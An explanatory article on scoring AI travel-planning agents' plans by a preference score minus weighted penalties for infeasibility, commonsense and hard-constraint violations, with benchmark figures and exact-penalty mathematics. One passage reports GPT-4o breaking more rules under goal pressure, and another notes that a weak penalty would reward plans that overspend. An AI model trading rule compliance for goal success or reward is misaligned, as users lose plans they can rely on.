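# Scoring plans by preference minus penalties: composite fitness metrics for infeasibility, commonsense violations and hard-constraint failures

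## The formula and the three kinds of violation

A composite fitness score for a plan is a measure of how well the plan suits the person who asked for it, minus a weighted sum of its rule violations. Researchers apply such scores to AI planning agents, which are programs that take a request in ordinary language, look up what is available and write a plan. The word "fitness" comes from evolutionary computation, a family of search methods in which a program scores each candidate's fitness, keeps the better candidates in each round and makes new ones from them.

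Travel planning is the main test case because a trip involves taste, money and facts about which flights exist. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 1,225 travel requests with a scoring script. It sorts the rules that a plan can break into three classes.

In one sample request from Xie and colleagues, a group of seven from Omaha wants to spend five days in two Colorado cities, from 14 to 18 March 2022. The group has a budget of $35,300 and is bringing pets, so the lodging must accept animals. To plan the trip, an agent queries six search tools (for cities, flights, driving distances, restaurants, attractions and lodging) over a closed database of nearly four million records. Its plan lists the city, transport, meals, attractions and lodging for each day. Twenty graduate students wrote reference plans for the benchmark, so every request has at least one plan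 that meets it in full. Xie and colleagues then reset each budget based on the cost of the reference plan, because the original budgets may have been too generous.

### TravelPlanner's constraint classes

Environment constraints are limits on what is available in the world. The two in TravelPlanner are a lack of flight or driving information between two cities and a lack of attractions listed for a city. An agent that finds no flight from Seattle to San Francisco has to change the route or the means of transport. A plan that relies on something absent from the database, such as a nonexistent Colorado hotel, is environmentally infeasible.

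Commonsense constraints are rules that nobody needs to state, and TravelPlanner has eight. A plan must use only entries from the database, include all key information, such as each night's lodging, keep each day's activities in that day's city, and follow a reasonable route between cities. It must also meet each lodging's minimum number of nights. It must not repeat restaurants or attractions, or combine conflicting forms of transport, such as flying and driving one's own car on the same trip.

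Hard constraints are the user's explicit requirements for budget, room type, house rules, cuisine and permitted transport. The Omaha group has two, the budget and the pets.

The categories are not clear-cut. Many travellers would happily eat at the same restaurant twice, and for them the rule against it is closer to a soft constraint, which improves a plan but is not required for it to be usable. Xie and colleagues concede that people define common sense differently and that their eight rules reflect their own consensus. Budgets are not always hard constraints either. *Trip+* (2026), a later travel benchmark, checks the total cost against a cap only where the user states one, and does not count a budget range that appears only in the user's profile as a hard constraint.

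TravelPlanner also does not score the environment class separately. When an agent finds no hotel in a city, it typically invents one or leaves the line blank, and the script records the failure under the commonsense rules on database entries and complete information. When GPT-4-Turbo had to gather its own information, only 31 to 37 per cent of its plans, depending on the difficulty of the request, used only entries in the database. The figure rose to between 72 and 79 per cent when the researchers supplied the information.

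### Four pass rates

The delivery rate is the share of requests for which the agent produces a finished plan within 30 steps. The micro and macro pass rates then measure compliance, separately for commonsense and for hard constraints:

$$\text{micro}=\frac{\sum_{p\in P}\sum_{c\in C_p}\mathbb{1}[p\text{ passes }c]}{\sum_{p\in P}|C_p|},\qquad \text{macro}=\frac{\sum_{p\in P}\mathbb{1}[p\text{ passes every }c\in C_p]}{|P|}$$

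Here $P$ is the set of plans, $C_p$ is the set of constraints that apply to plan $p$, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent writes two plans, each subject to the eight commonsense rules, and one plan breaks two rules while the other breaks none. The micro rate is 14 out of 16, or 87.5 per cent, and the macro rate is 50 per cent. The final pass rate is the share of plans that satisfy every commonsense and every hard constraint.

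Micro and macro pass rates can differ widely. With the information supplied, GPT-4-Turbo passed 80.6 per cent of the individual commonsense checks on the test set, but only 15.2 per cent of its plans passed all eight. If the checks were independent and each had an 80.6 per cent pass rate, about 18 per cent of plans would pass all eight, so most of the drop comes from requiring every check to pass. The model's final pass rate was 4.4 per cent, and 0.6 per cent when it had to find the information itself. These figures are for a model of early 2024, and later systems do far better.

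The rates can also move in opposite directions. Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner*, gave a GPT-4o planner a loop that repairs budget overruns. The final pass rate rose from 25 to 35 per cent, while the commonsense micro rate fell from 88.9 to 81.1 per cent. Whether the new system is better overall depends on which rate matters more.

None of the four rates measures how much the Omaha group would enjoy the trip. Two plans that obey the rules get the same marks, even if the group would love the places in one and merely tolerate those in the other. The composite score is meant to put enjoyment and violations on one scale.

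### The general formula

For a plan $x$, the score is

$$F(x)=R(x)-\lambda_E V_E(x)-\lambda_C V_C(x)-\lambda_H V_H(x).$$

$R(x)$, the preference score, measures how well the plan suits the user's wishes. $V_E$, $V_C$ and $V_H$ are the amounts of environmental infeasibility, commonsense violation and hard-constraint violation in the plan. Each $\lambda$ is a penalty weight, the number of preference points the evaluator deducts for each unit of the corresponding violation. A feasible plan has no violations in any of the three classes, so its score is $R(x)$. Combining several measures into one number is called scalarisation.

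One paper states all four terms together. Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Human Preference Alignment for Natural Language Planning with LLMs*, define

$$f_{\text{metric}}(x)=R(x)-\gamma_1 g_{\text{env}}(x)-\gamma_2 g_{\text{com}}(x)-\gamma_3 g_{\text{hard}}(x),$$

where the $\gamma$s are penalty weights and the $g$s measure violations of the three TravelPlanner classes. $R(x)$ is a sum of scores $r_t(x)$, one for each step of the plan, from a language model that they trained on human preferences. Their vocabulary differs a little from the usage here: they reserve "fitness value" for $R(x)$ and call the composite an evaluation metric. The paper runs to two pages. It gives no values for the $\gamma$s and does not explain how $g$ turns a broken rule into a number, so nobody could recompute the metric from it.

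Zhou and colleagues use the preference score inside an evolutionary search that rewrites faulty parts of a plan. They report a success rate of 84.31 per cent on TravelPlanner, against 80.52 per cent for the best competing method. On another benchmark, Natural Plan, they report 87.11 per cent for trip planning and 80.74 per cent for scheduling meetings. They list preference scores in separate columns from success rates, and neither set appears to contain values of $f_{\text{metric}}$, so the results are evidence more about the search method than about the composite.

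However, under one of the three models that supplied the preference ratings, all eight methods in the comparison scored between 85.4 and 89.0. The method that made a single attempt scored 86.2, although its success rate on TravelPlanner was 3.56 per cent. The paper does not specify which tasks the preference scores cover, so comparing them with success rates is only a rough guide. But if preference scores vary this little across methods whose success rates differ by 80 points, the composite metric must rely almost entirely on its penalty terms to distinguish usable plans from unusable ones.

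The four-term formula is best treated as one of a family of metrics with different terms, rather than as an accepted standard. *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026), a survey, tabulates which constraints each travel-planning study considers. It lists several studies that use TravelPlanner under hard, commonsense and environment constraints. It lists three studies of personalised planning, on the datasets TripTailor, RealTravel and TripCraft, under hard, soft and commonsense constraints, but not environment constraints.

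Other metrics of this kind add points for rules kept instead of subtracting them for rules broken. *Planner-R1* (2025) trains a model on a weighted sum of TravelPlanner's pass measures, with no preference term. Rewarding kept rules ranks plans for the same request in the same order as penalizing broken ones, because $\lambda$ times the fraction of rules kept equals $\lambda$ minus $\lambda$ times the fraction broken, so the two scores differ only by a constant.

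### Three plans for Colorado

Suppose an evaluator rates preference from 0 to 10, counts violations, and sets the weights at $\lambda_E=3$, $\lambda_C=2$ and $\lambda_H=2$. Three agents each submit a plan for the Omaha group. Plan A follows every rule but is rather dull. Plan B is close to what the group wanted but costs 37,065 dollars, which is 1,765 dollars (5 per cent) over budget. Plan C is nearly as attractive as Plan B, but its hotel is not in the database.

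| Plan | Fault | $R$ | $V_E$ | $V_C$ | $V_H$ | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| B | over budget | 9.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9.5 − 2 = 7.5 |
| C | invented hotel | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 − 3 = 6 |

Both violating plans score higher than the feasible one. This is masking, where a high preference score outweighs the penalty and the total doesn't reveal the violation. A score of 6 could belong to a decent trip or to a very appealing one with no accommodation. Larger weights would reverse the order, and the dominance condition gives the smallest weight at which every feasible plan scores higher than every violating one.

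Plan C also shows why the boundaries between the classes matter. An evaluator who keeps all eight of TravelPlanner's commonsense checks and adds an environment penalty will penalize the invented hotel twice, once in each class. Plan C then scores 9 − 3 − 2 = 4 and falls below plan A, even though the plans and the weights are the same as before.

### What counts as one unit of violation

The formula leaves $V$ undefined, and published scores fill it in at least four ways.

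The simplest penalty is a yes/no flag. *Behavior2Trip* (2026) deducts 1 from the score for an agent's whole sequence of actions if any tool or memory call returns an error. Ten failed calls lead to the same deduction as one, so after the first failure the penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid another.

*TRIP-Bench* (2026) counts violations separately for basic feasibility, sound planning and the user's own constraints, and sets two pass marks based on the counts. The strict mark requires zero violations in every class. The loose mark requires zero feasibility violations but allows up to two planning violations and one broken user constraint, so plan B would fail the strict mark and pass the loose one. The count depends on what is treated as one violation. TravelPlanner's database rule is a single check on the whole plan, so a plan with one invented restaurant fails it just as a plan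 with nine does.

*Planner-R1* uses fractions, dividing the number of satisfied constraints by the number that apply. This makes requests of different complexity comparable, but each constraint counts for less when more of them apply. The Omaha group has two hard constraints, so plan B's budget overrun counts as half a unit. For a traveller whose only hard constraint was the budget, the same overrun would count as a whole unit.

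The last option is to measure size. Nimasha and colleagues score the budget on a scale from 100 points, for a plan at least 10 per cent under it, through 90 for hitting it exactly, down to 0 for a plan more than 30 per cent over. Outside tourism, *Development of a Bio-Inspired Routing Algorithm According to Values of Solidarity* (2026) mixes two kinds of measure in a score for bicycle delivery routes. Each broken constraint, such as excess weight, adds a penalty of 1, and a further penalty grows with the disparity between the distances that different riders cover. (Lower fitness is better there, so the penalties carry a plus sign.)

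For plan B, with $R=9.5$ and $\lambda_H=2$ throughout, the choice of measure gives these results:

| Measure of the overrun | $V_H$ | $F$ |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no flag | 1 | 7.5 |
| Count of broken requirements | 1 | 7.5 |
| Fraction of requirements broken | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| Overrun as a share of the budget | 0.05 | 9.4 |
| Overrun in dollars | 1,765 | −3,520.5 |

A penalty weight therefore can't be interpreted without its unit. A weight of 2 can be a moderate deduction, a negligible one, or one large enough to rule out the plan, depending on the row.

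The scale of $R$ matters in the same way. If the evaluator rated preference from 0 to 100 without changing the weights, plan A would score 50 and plan B 93, and the budget penalty would have little effect. *Trip+* averages its preference rules within four families (comfort and pace, transport convenience, budget and value, interests) and then across the families, so a family with many rules has no more influence than one with few. Zhou and colleagues add up step scores instead. If those scores are positive, a seven-day plan will tend to get a higher $R$ than a three-day plan of the same quality, and a fixed $\gamma$ will reduce the longer plan's score by a smaller proportion. *MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) makes this dependence on normalisation and weights its main objection to fixing a single score before a search begins.

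Noise in $R$ is another complication. Nimasha and colleagues had GPT-4o and three people rate the personalisation of 100 plans from 1 to 5, and found strong agreement between the model and the people (a weighted kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But if a five-point rating is stretched over a scale from 0 to 10, each step is worth 2.5 points, so a one-step disagreement between two reasonable judges would outweigh the whole penalty for exceeding the budget.

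### Where the scores are used

Researchers put such scores to three uses, and masking has different consequences in each.

To rank systems, an evaluator averages the score over many requests, and the weights determine which system comes first. Some researchers instead report the measures separately. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) does this for agents in situations where obeying the rules got in the way of the goal. Under high pressure, GPT-4o's rule adherence fell from 0.711 to 0.545, while its goal success, which included goals reached by breaking a rule, rose from 0.609 to 0.690. Whether that makes it a better or worse agent depends on how much goal success is needed to make up for a given loss of adherence, and a penalty weight sets that amount.

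In search, a program generates many candidate plans and uses the score to choose which to keep. Masking then directly affects the output, so a search over plans A, B and C would return plan B for the Omaha group. *A Hybrid GA LLM Framework for Structured Task Optimization* (2025) guards against this by checking hard constraints with separate code. A candidate that fails gets a very low fitness score or is removed from the population immediately, regardless of how a language model scores its other qualities.

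In training, the score becomes the reward that a model learns to increase. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) trains pairs of agents on an additive travel reward that gives itinerary quality a weight of 0.57, with penalties of 0.10 for invalid assignments and 0.05 for conflicting entries. Budget fit is part of the quality term, so overspending lowers that term but has no separate penalty. *TripScore* (2025) uses one score for both evaluation and training, but adds a feasibility gate that gives no credit for quality until the plan passes its checks. Without a gate or a sufficient penalty, a model that produced plans A and B for the same request would receive the larger reward for B, and training would make overspending more likely.

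## When a penalty is large enough: the mathematics

How large a penalty must be depends on what it has to guarantee. In a search, it only has to be large enough that the top-scoring plan is feasible. Ranking individual plans requires a larger penalty, because every feasible plan should score above every violating one. Guarantees about a system's average score require a still larger penalty, and in some cases no finite penalty is enough.

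### The dominance condition

Suppose preference scores run from $R_{\min}$ to $R_{\max}$, and let $\delta_k$ be the smallest amount by which a plan can violate class $k$ (environment, commonsense or hard). The worst case is a comparison between the dullest feasible plan, which scores $R_{\min}$, and a violating plan with the highest possible preference score and one minimal violation. The violating plan scores $R_{\max}-\lambda_k\delta_k$, so the feasible plan comes out ahead only if

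$$\lambda_k\,\delta_k > R_{\max}-R_{\min}\quad\text{for each class }k.$$

This is the dominance condition. It also covers all other pairs, because any other feasible plan scores at least $R_{\min}$ and any other violating plan scores no more than the one in the worst case.

For plans A to C, preference runs from 0 to 10 and violations come in whole units, so each weight must exceed 10. The weights in that example were only 3, 2 and 2, so a high preference score could easily mask a violation. If the evaluator measured $V_C$ as the fraction of TravelPlanner's eight commonsense rules that a plan breaks, one broken rule would count as 0.125 and $\lambda_C$ would have to exceed 80. If the evaluator switched from counts to fractions but left $\lambda_C$ at 11, a broken rule would deduct only 1.375 points.

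The condition uses the range of possible preference scores. If a judge rates every plan in a sample between 4 and 9, a weight just above 5 is enough for that sample. Setting the weight this low is risky when the score guides search or training, because both tend to produce plans with higher preference scores than any in the sample.

### Violations that can be arbitrarily small

The dominance condition assumes that there is a smallest violation. Suppose instead that $V_H$ is the budget overrun as a share of the budget. For any weight $\lambda$, a plan with $R=10$ and an overrun below $10/\lambda$ outscores a feasible plan with $R=0$. At $\lambda=1{,}000$ that includes any overrun below 1 per cent, or $353 for the Omaha group with its budget of $35,300. A weight of 10,000 shrinks the window to $35.30 but doesn't close it, and neither does any larger number. (Prices come in whole cents, so strictly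 there is a smallest overrun. The weight it requires is 35.3 million.)

One remedy is to add a fixed penalty for any overrun, setting $V_H$ to 1 plus the overrun share for plans over budget and to 0 for the rest. $V_H$ is then at least 1 for every overrun, so a weight above 10 restores dominance, and the score still separates small overruns from large ones. The drawback is that going one cent over budget lowers the score by more than 10 points. That may be right for a group with exactly $35,300 in the bank, but it is harsh if the group's budget was a rough figure.

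### Exact penalties and Lagrange multipliers

Optimisation theorists usually ask for something weaker than dominance. They want the penalised problem to have the same optimum as the constrained one, which here is the best feasible plan. A penalty that achieves this at a finite weight is called exact. *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (Dolgopolik, 2018) traces the method to work by Eremin and Zangwill.

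With one kind of violation, let $x^*$ be the best feasible plan. It gets the top score whenever

$$\lambda>\sup_{y:\,V(y)>0}\frac{R(y)-R(x^*)}{V(y)}.$$

The ratio is the preference gained per unit of violation, and the supremum is the highest such ratio among violating plans. Relative to plan A, the ratio is 4.5 for plan B's budget overrun and 4 for plan C's invented hotel. If those were the only candidates, a $\lambda_H$ above 4.5 and a $\lambda_E$ above 4 would rank plan A first, though dominance over all possible plans requires weights above 10.

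A penalty can also be exact when violations can be arbitrarily small, provided that small violations yield only small gains. Suppose the best plan within the Omaha budget scores 7, and each extra 1 per cent of spending raises the best attainable score by 0.3, up to a maximum of 10 at 10 per cent over. With the overrun measured as a share of the budget, the gain is 30 points per unit. At $\lambda=20$, the plan that is 10 per cent over scores 10 − 2 = 8 and beats the plan within budget. At $\lambda=40$, it scores 10 − 4 = 6, and plans with smaller overruns also score below 7.

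The threshold of 30 is the budget constraint's Lagrange multiplier, or shadow price, which is the rate at which the best attainable score rises as the budget increases. When the penalty exceeds this rate, overspending loses more points than it gains.

However, this only guarantees that the right plan ranks first. At $\lambda=40$, a plan that scores 7.3 before the penalty and is 1 per cent over budget gets 6.9, which still beats plan A's 5. That is enough for a search that returns only the top plan, but a full ranking would still contain masking.

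*Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a textbook chapter, gives the general result for penalties proportional to the size of each violation. If a strict local solution satisfies the usual first-order conditions, it is also a local optimum of the penalised problem for any weight above the largest multiplier (in absolute value). The chapter's simplest example is to minimise $x$ subject to $x\ge 1$, where the multiplier is 1. The penalised function is $x+\mu\max(0,1-x)$, where $\mu$ is the weight, and its slope for $x<1$ is $1-\mu$. If $\mu$ is greater than 1, moving below $x=1$ increases the total, so the minimum is at $x=1$. If $\mu$ is less than 1, the total keeps falling as $x$ decreases, so the penalised problem has no minimum.

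A local optimum only has to beat its neighbours, so this theorem does not rule out a very different plan with a better score. Mangasarian (1983), in *Sufficiency of Exact Penalty Minimization*, proves a global version for convex problems. In a convex problem any blend of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable, and its quality is at least the corresponding blend of theirs. His result also needs a constraint qualification, for which it is enough that some solution satisfies every constraint with room to spare. (Linear constraints need no spare room.)

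That spare room gives an upper bound on the multiplier. To compute it, the evaluator takes any solution with slack on every constraint and divides its shortfall from the optimum by its smallest slack. In the budget example, suppose a plan costs 10 per cent less than the budget and scores 3, which is 4 points below the best feasible plan. Any weight above 4/0.1 = 40 is then safe. Zangwill's older threshold adds 1 to the shortfall and gives 50. Both are above the true threshold of 30. Mangasarian shows that the same reasoning applies to the "big-M" method in linear programming, which attaches a "sufficiently large" penalty $M$ to artificial variables.

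Travel planning is not convex, because a plan cannot combine 40 per cent of one hotel with 60 per cent of another. Quality therefore tends to jump. If a slightly better hotel raised the Omaha group's quality score from 7 to 9 but put the group $50 (0.14 per cent) over budget, the penalty weight would have to exceed 1,412 for the plan within budget to score higher.

*Norm-Cone Conjugation for Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) characterises the exact weights for problems like this using the value function, which gives the best attainable result for each amount by which the constraint is relaxed. In the travel example, a weight $\lambda$ is exact if no relaxation of the budget, large or small, raises the best attainable score by more than $\lambda$ points per unit. One upgrade that goes slightly over budget can therefore determine how large the weight must be for the whole problem.

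Dolgopolik's matching local condition is that a penalty is exact at a local optimum if and only if the gain per unit of violation stays bounded as violating solutions approach that optimum. He adds that computing this bound directly is very difficult in all but trivial cases. For a travel planner, the formula for the weight is also circular, because it contains the score of the best feasible plan, which the search is trying to find.

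The composite score has three weights, and *Exact penalty functions with multidimensional penalty parameter and adaptive penalty updates* (2021) extends the theory to several weights. The penalty is globally exact if the penalised problem has the same optimal solutions as the constrained one whenever every weight is large enough. Finding one set of weights at which the two problems have the same optimal value is enough to prove this. An evaluator with a few hundred stored candidate plans can check whether the values match by enumerating the plans, but the result holds only for those candidates.

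The shape of the penalty matters as much as the weight. Suppose the evaluator squares the overrun, so that the penalty grows faster than the overrun does. In the example where each extra 1 per cent of spending adds 0.3 points, the net gain from an overrun $s$ is $30s-\lambda s^2$, which is highest at $s=15/\lambda$. At $\lambda=1{,}000$ the highest-scoring plan is 1.5 per cent over budget, or about $530. At $\lambda=10{,}000$ it is about $53 over. The overrun never reaches zero, since squaring makes the penalty on the first few dollars almost zero. Dolgopolik shows that the problem is general, because a penalty that is smooth at the edge of the feasible region has zero slope there and so is usually not exact.

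Squared penalties are still popular because gradient-based methods work better on smooth functions. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) use a squared penalty to train agents that explore an environment under safety or cost limits. They prove that the final agent comes within a chosen tolerance of the best attainable objective and of satisfying the constraint. Because this guarantee allows small violations, it is reasonable for a soft budget but poorly suited to a visa requirement.

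### Averages over many plans

Dominance for single plans does not carry over to averages. System X produces ten feasible plans, each with $R=5$, and averages 5. System Y produces ten plans with $R=9$, one of which contains a violation. At $\lambda=12$ the dominance condition holds, and Y's violating plan scores 9 − 12 = −3, below every plan from X. But Y still averages (90 − 12)/10 = 7.8, because its other nine plans each score 9. Y's average falls below X's only if $9-\lambda/10<5$, which requires $\lambda>40$.

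In general, if a system's average preference score is $\Delta$ points higher than that of a violation-free rival and it commits $p$ violations per plan, the rival wins only if $\lambda>\Delta/p$. With one violation in a hundred plans instead of ten, Y would stay ahead until the weight passed 400. Averaging over $n$ requests divides the cost of a single violation by $n$ and leaves the preference gap alone. To guarantee that any system with a violation ranks below any system without one, the evaluator needs

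$$\lambda_k\,\delta_k>n\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min}).$$

Across all 1,225 TravelPlanner requests, with preference rated from 0 to 10 and violations counted in whole units, the penalty weight would have to exceed 12,250. It would also have to rise with every request added to the benchmark.

It isn't obvious that Y should lose. Nine users get a much better trip from Y than from X, and one gets a trip with a fault. Most people would choose Y if the fault is a repeated restaurant, but if it is a missing hotel, the choice depends on how bad it is to be stranded. Whoever sets the weight at 12 implicitly answers that question, since X and Y then tie only when a third of Y's plans contain a violation (the indifference rate).

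Averaging before penalising causes a different error. Five trips 10 per cent over budget and five 10 per cent under are, on average, exactly on budget. Wolf and colleagues raise this objection to earlier guarantees for constrained reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Those guarantees bound the average value of the constraint over all the training rounds, so slack in one round can cancel a violation in another. The evaluator can avoid this by setting $V$ to zero for plans within the limit, penalising each of the others separately, and only then averaging.

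### Trade-offs that no weight selects

Sometimes the evaluator wants a compromise, for instance because no plan can meet the request in full. A weighted sum may then be unable to find it. Suppose three candidates differ in their preference scores and in how many minor rules they break:

| Plan | Violations | $R$ | $F$ at $\lambda=0.5$ | $F$ at $\lambda=2$ | $F$ at $\lambda=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
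| J | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| K | 1 | 6 | 5.5 | 4 | 2 |
| L | 2 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 1 |

Plan K is efficient: any plan that is better on one measure is worse on the other. But K beats J only if $\lambda<1$ and beats L only if $\lambda>3$, so no weight makes K the winner. As the weight rises past 2, the winner changes from L, which has two violations, to J, which has none.

*ParetoChat* (2026) uses the standard term "unsupported" for a point like K. On a graph of preference against violations, K lies below the straight line from J to L. Ranking plans by a weighted sum is equivalent to sliding a straight line across the graph, and whatever the weights, the line touches J or L before K.

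Any optimum of a weighted sum with positive weights is efficient. The converse, that some set of weights will find any given efficient solution, requires the set of attainable scores to be convex (after adding every point that is worse on some measure). *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), which is about the design of physical structures, states both results. Problems built from discrete choices often fail the convexity requirement. *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems* (2024) warns that the method may work poorly on travelling-salesman problems, which involve finding the best order in which to visit a set of cities. Many itineraries contain a small problem of that kind. *On the Computation of the Efficient Frontier in Advanced Sparse Portfolio Optimization* (2025) finds that the converse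 also fails for investment portfolios that may hold only a limited number of assets.

Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, isolates the effect with a curve simple enough to check by hand. Two costs, $c_1$ and $c_2$, run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The efficient solutions lie on $c_2=1-0.5c_1-0.5c_1^2$, which bulges away from the ideal point at (0, 0). The balanced solution has both costs at about 0.562, so its weighted sum is also about 0.562 for any weights. The two endpoints, (0, 1) and (1, 0), have sums of $1-w$ and $w$, where $w$ is the weight on $c_1$. One of these is always 0.5 or less, so an endpoint always beats the balanced solution. Frommann tried 99 weights on 10,001 points along the curve, and the weighted sum returned only the endpoints.

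He ran the same sweep with other formulas. The weighted Tchebycheff method, which minimises the largest weighted distance from the ideal point and adds a small term to break ties, reached almost the whole curve. With a product of desirability scores, each between 0 and 1, the solutions clustered around the balanced one and away from the endpoints, because one factor is zero at each endpoint.

If the rules are hard and a feasible plan exists, missing plan K is no loss, since K breaks a rule. The limitation matters more inside $R$, where several soft qualities are usually added together. Suppose three feasible plans score 9, 4 and 1 for comfort and 1, 4 and 9 for the traveller's interests. Any weighted average gives the balanced plan 4 and at least one of the others 5 or more, so the balanced plan never ranks first, even for a traveller who would like a bit of both.

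### Compensation between measures

Frommann describes the weighted sum as fully compensatory, meaning that a gain on one criterion can offset a loss on another. Masking is an unwanted case of this. The same problem arises when statisticians combine several figures about a country into one index. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) illustrates it with two imaginary countries, one scoring 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four equally weighted indicators and the other scoring 6 on all four. Their sums are equal, although life in the two countries would be very different. The geometric mean (the fourth root of the product) is 2.14 for the first country and 6 for the second. It also gives countries more incentive to improve low scores. Raising one of the first country's 1s to a 2 would increase its geometric mean by 19 per cent, while an extra point on one indicator would increase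 the second country's by only 4 per cent.

The weights in a linear sum set how much of one term offsets a given amount of another. The handbook points out that people usually think of weights as measures of importance, which is a mistake for both sums and geometric means. Setting $\lambda_E=3$ and $\lambda_H=2$ therefore doesn't mean that the evaluator considers the environment one and a half times as important as the user's requirements.

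An additive score also requires preference independence, which means that the rate at which a person would trade any two measures doesn't depend on the levels of the others. The handbook calls this a very strong condition and gives a counterexample from ecology, in which several acidifying pollutants together did substantially more harm to plants than the sum of their separate effects.

Travel plans also violate the condition. Better restaurants in Colorado are worth much less to a group whose hotel doesn't exist than to a group with somewhere to sleep. The value of an extra point of $R$ therefore depends on $V_E$. No choice of $\lambda_E$ can represent this dependence, because the linear formula gives the point the same value whatever $V_E$ is.

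Other ways of combining the measures limit or forbid compensation. The table below applies four of them, along with the linear sum, to plan A (feasible but dull), plan B (over budget) and plan C (invented hotel). For the product and the minimum, preference is divided by 10 and compliance is the share of rules kept. Plan B scores 0.5 for compliance because it meets one of its two hard constraints, and plan C scores 0.875 because it keeps seven of the eight commonsense rules.

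| Method | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear sum with weights 3, 2 and 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 6 | B, C, A |
| Product of the shares | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.788 | C, A, B |
| Smallest share | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.875 | C, then A and B tied |
| Preference share, or 0 after any violation | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | A, then B and C tied |
| Lexicographic order | – | – | – | A, B, C |

A lexicographic order ranks plans first by their number of violations and uses preference only to break ties.

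The product and the minimum both rank the plan with the invented hotel first. They heavily penalize very low values, but satisfying seven rules out of eight does not produce a low value. They prevent compensation only if a violation reduces some factor to zero, which makes the product a feasibility gate. Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024) make a related criticism of power means, a family of averages that includes the geometric mean. A power mean is an ordinary average of transformed data, so compensation persists on the transformed scale. For example, the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms.

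If violations are counted in whole numbers, a linear sum can reproduce a lexicographic order. Equal weights above 10 are enough to rank plans by their total number of violations and then by preference. Ranking the classes of violation as well requires much larger weights. Suppose any environmental failure should outweigh all hard-constraint failures, and any hard-constraint failure should outweigh all eight commonsense failures. With $\lambda_C=11$, $\lambda_H$ must exceed 10 + 8 × 11 = 98. With $\lambda_H=99$ and up to five hard constraints, $\lambda_E$ must exceed 10 + 88 + 495 = 593. Sorting the plans class by class gives the same order without weights.

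Evaluators can also compare whole systems without exchange rates. Under Condorcet's rule, one system beats another if it does better on a majority of the measures, however small the margins. The OECD handbook recommends this approach when weights are supposed to express importance. However, there may be no winner. In a 60-indicator example that the handbook takes from Condorcet, *a* beats *b* on 33, *b* beats *c* on 42, and *c* beats *a* on 35.

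### What linear sums offer and what large weights cost

Frommann attributes the popularity of linear sums to their simplicity, smoothness and ease of implementation. Anyone with the component scores can recompute the total and see which penalty lowered it. Letting one quality compensate for another is also appropriate for many soft qualities, since most travellers would accept a plainer hotel for a better location.

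The strongest argument for linear penalties is that they are graded. Suppose a search begins with twenty candidates, all infeasible. A gate scores every one zero, so the search can't distinguish a plan with one fault from a plan with six. A linear sum gives those plans different scores, which can guide the search. It also identifies near misses, such as a plan $20 over budget that a user could fix by skipping a taxi.

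Large weights keep this ordering by number of faults but make differences in preference a small part of the variation in scores. Suppose that, across a set of plans, the standard deviation is 1.5 points for preference scores and 1 for violation counts, and the two are independent. At a weight of 2, preference accounts for 36 per cent of the variance in the composite score. At a weight of 11, which satisfies the dominance condition, it accounts for less than 2 per cent. Feasible plans still score $R$, so a search that has found several can still choose the best one. Averaging feasible and violating plans together, or rescaling all the scores to a common range, loses the information about preference.

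Large weights also magnify the effect of mistakes in the rules. At a weight of 11, a plan with a perfect preference score of 10 and one violation scores −1, below the least preferred feasible plan. That is defensible if the violation is a hotel that does not exist, but much less so if it is a second visit to a restaurant the traveller loved or a false alarm from the checking script.

Very large penalties can also make the optimisation harder. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* explains that as the weight on a squared penalty grows, the penalised objective curves far more sharply in some directions than in others, which makes many standard algorithms perform poorly.

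Guaranteeing the order of averages over 1,225 requests requires a weight of 12,250, at which a single violation cancels the entire preference range. The leaderboard would in effect rank systems by number of violations and use preference to break ties. An evaluator who wants that ranking can report the two figures in separate columns without a weight.

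## How planning benchmarks combine constraints and preferences

To prevent a high preference score from offsetting a violation, an evaluator can set very large penalty weights or score preferences and violations separately. Designers of travel benchmarks mostly score them separately, but they disagree about which faults make a plan infeasible and how to treat infeasible plans. The choice matters because *TourPlanner* (2026) notes that agents find it hard to satisfy hard and soft constraints together, and the scoring rule determines how much credit they get for satisfying only one kind.

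### Hard goals first, then penalties for taste

The cleanest separation predates language-model agents. Ibáñez-Ruiz, Sebastiá and Onaindia (2017), in *Evaluating the quality of tourist agendas customized to different travel styles*, treat a day of sightseeing as a problem for a solver, a program that searches for the best solution within a set of formal rules. Hard goals, such as ending the day where the tourist asked to, must hold, and so must opening hours and travel times. A plan that breaks any of these is not a candidate and never gets a score. Among the remaining plans, the solver looks for the lowest total penalty for unmet preferences:

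$$M_1=P_{U1}+P_{\text{journey}}+P_{\#\text{visits}}+P_{\text{occup}}.$$

Each penalty is meant to range from 0 to 1. $P_{U1}$ is the share of the recommended places' total value that the plan leaves out, and $P_{\text{journey}}$ is the share of the day spent travelling. $P_{\#\text{visits}}$ depends on whether the tourist wants many or few visits, and $P_{\text{occup}}$ depends on whether they want a full or relaxed day.

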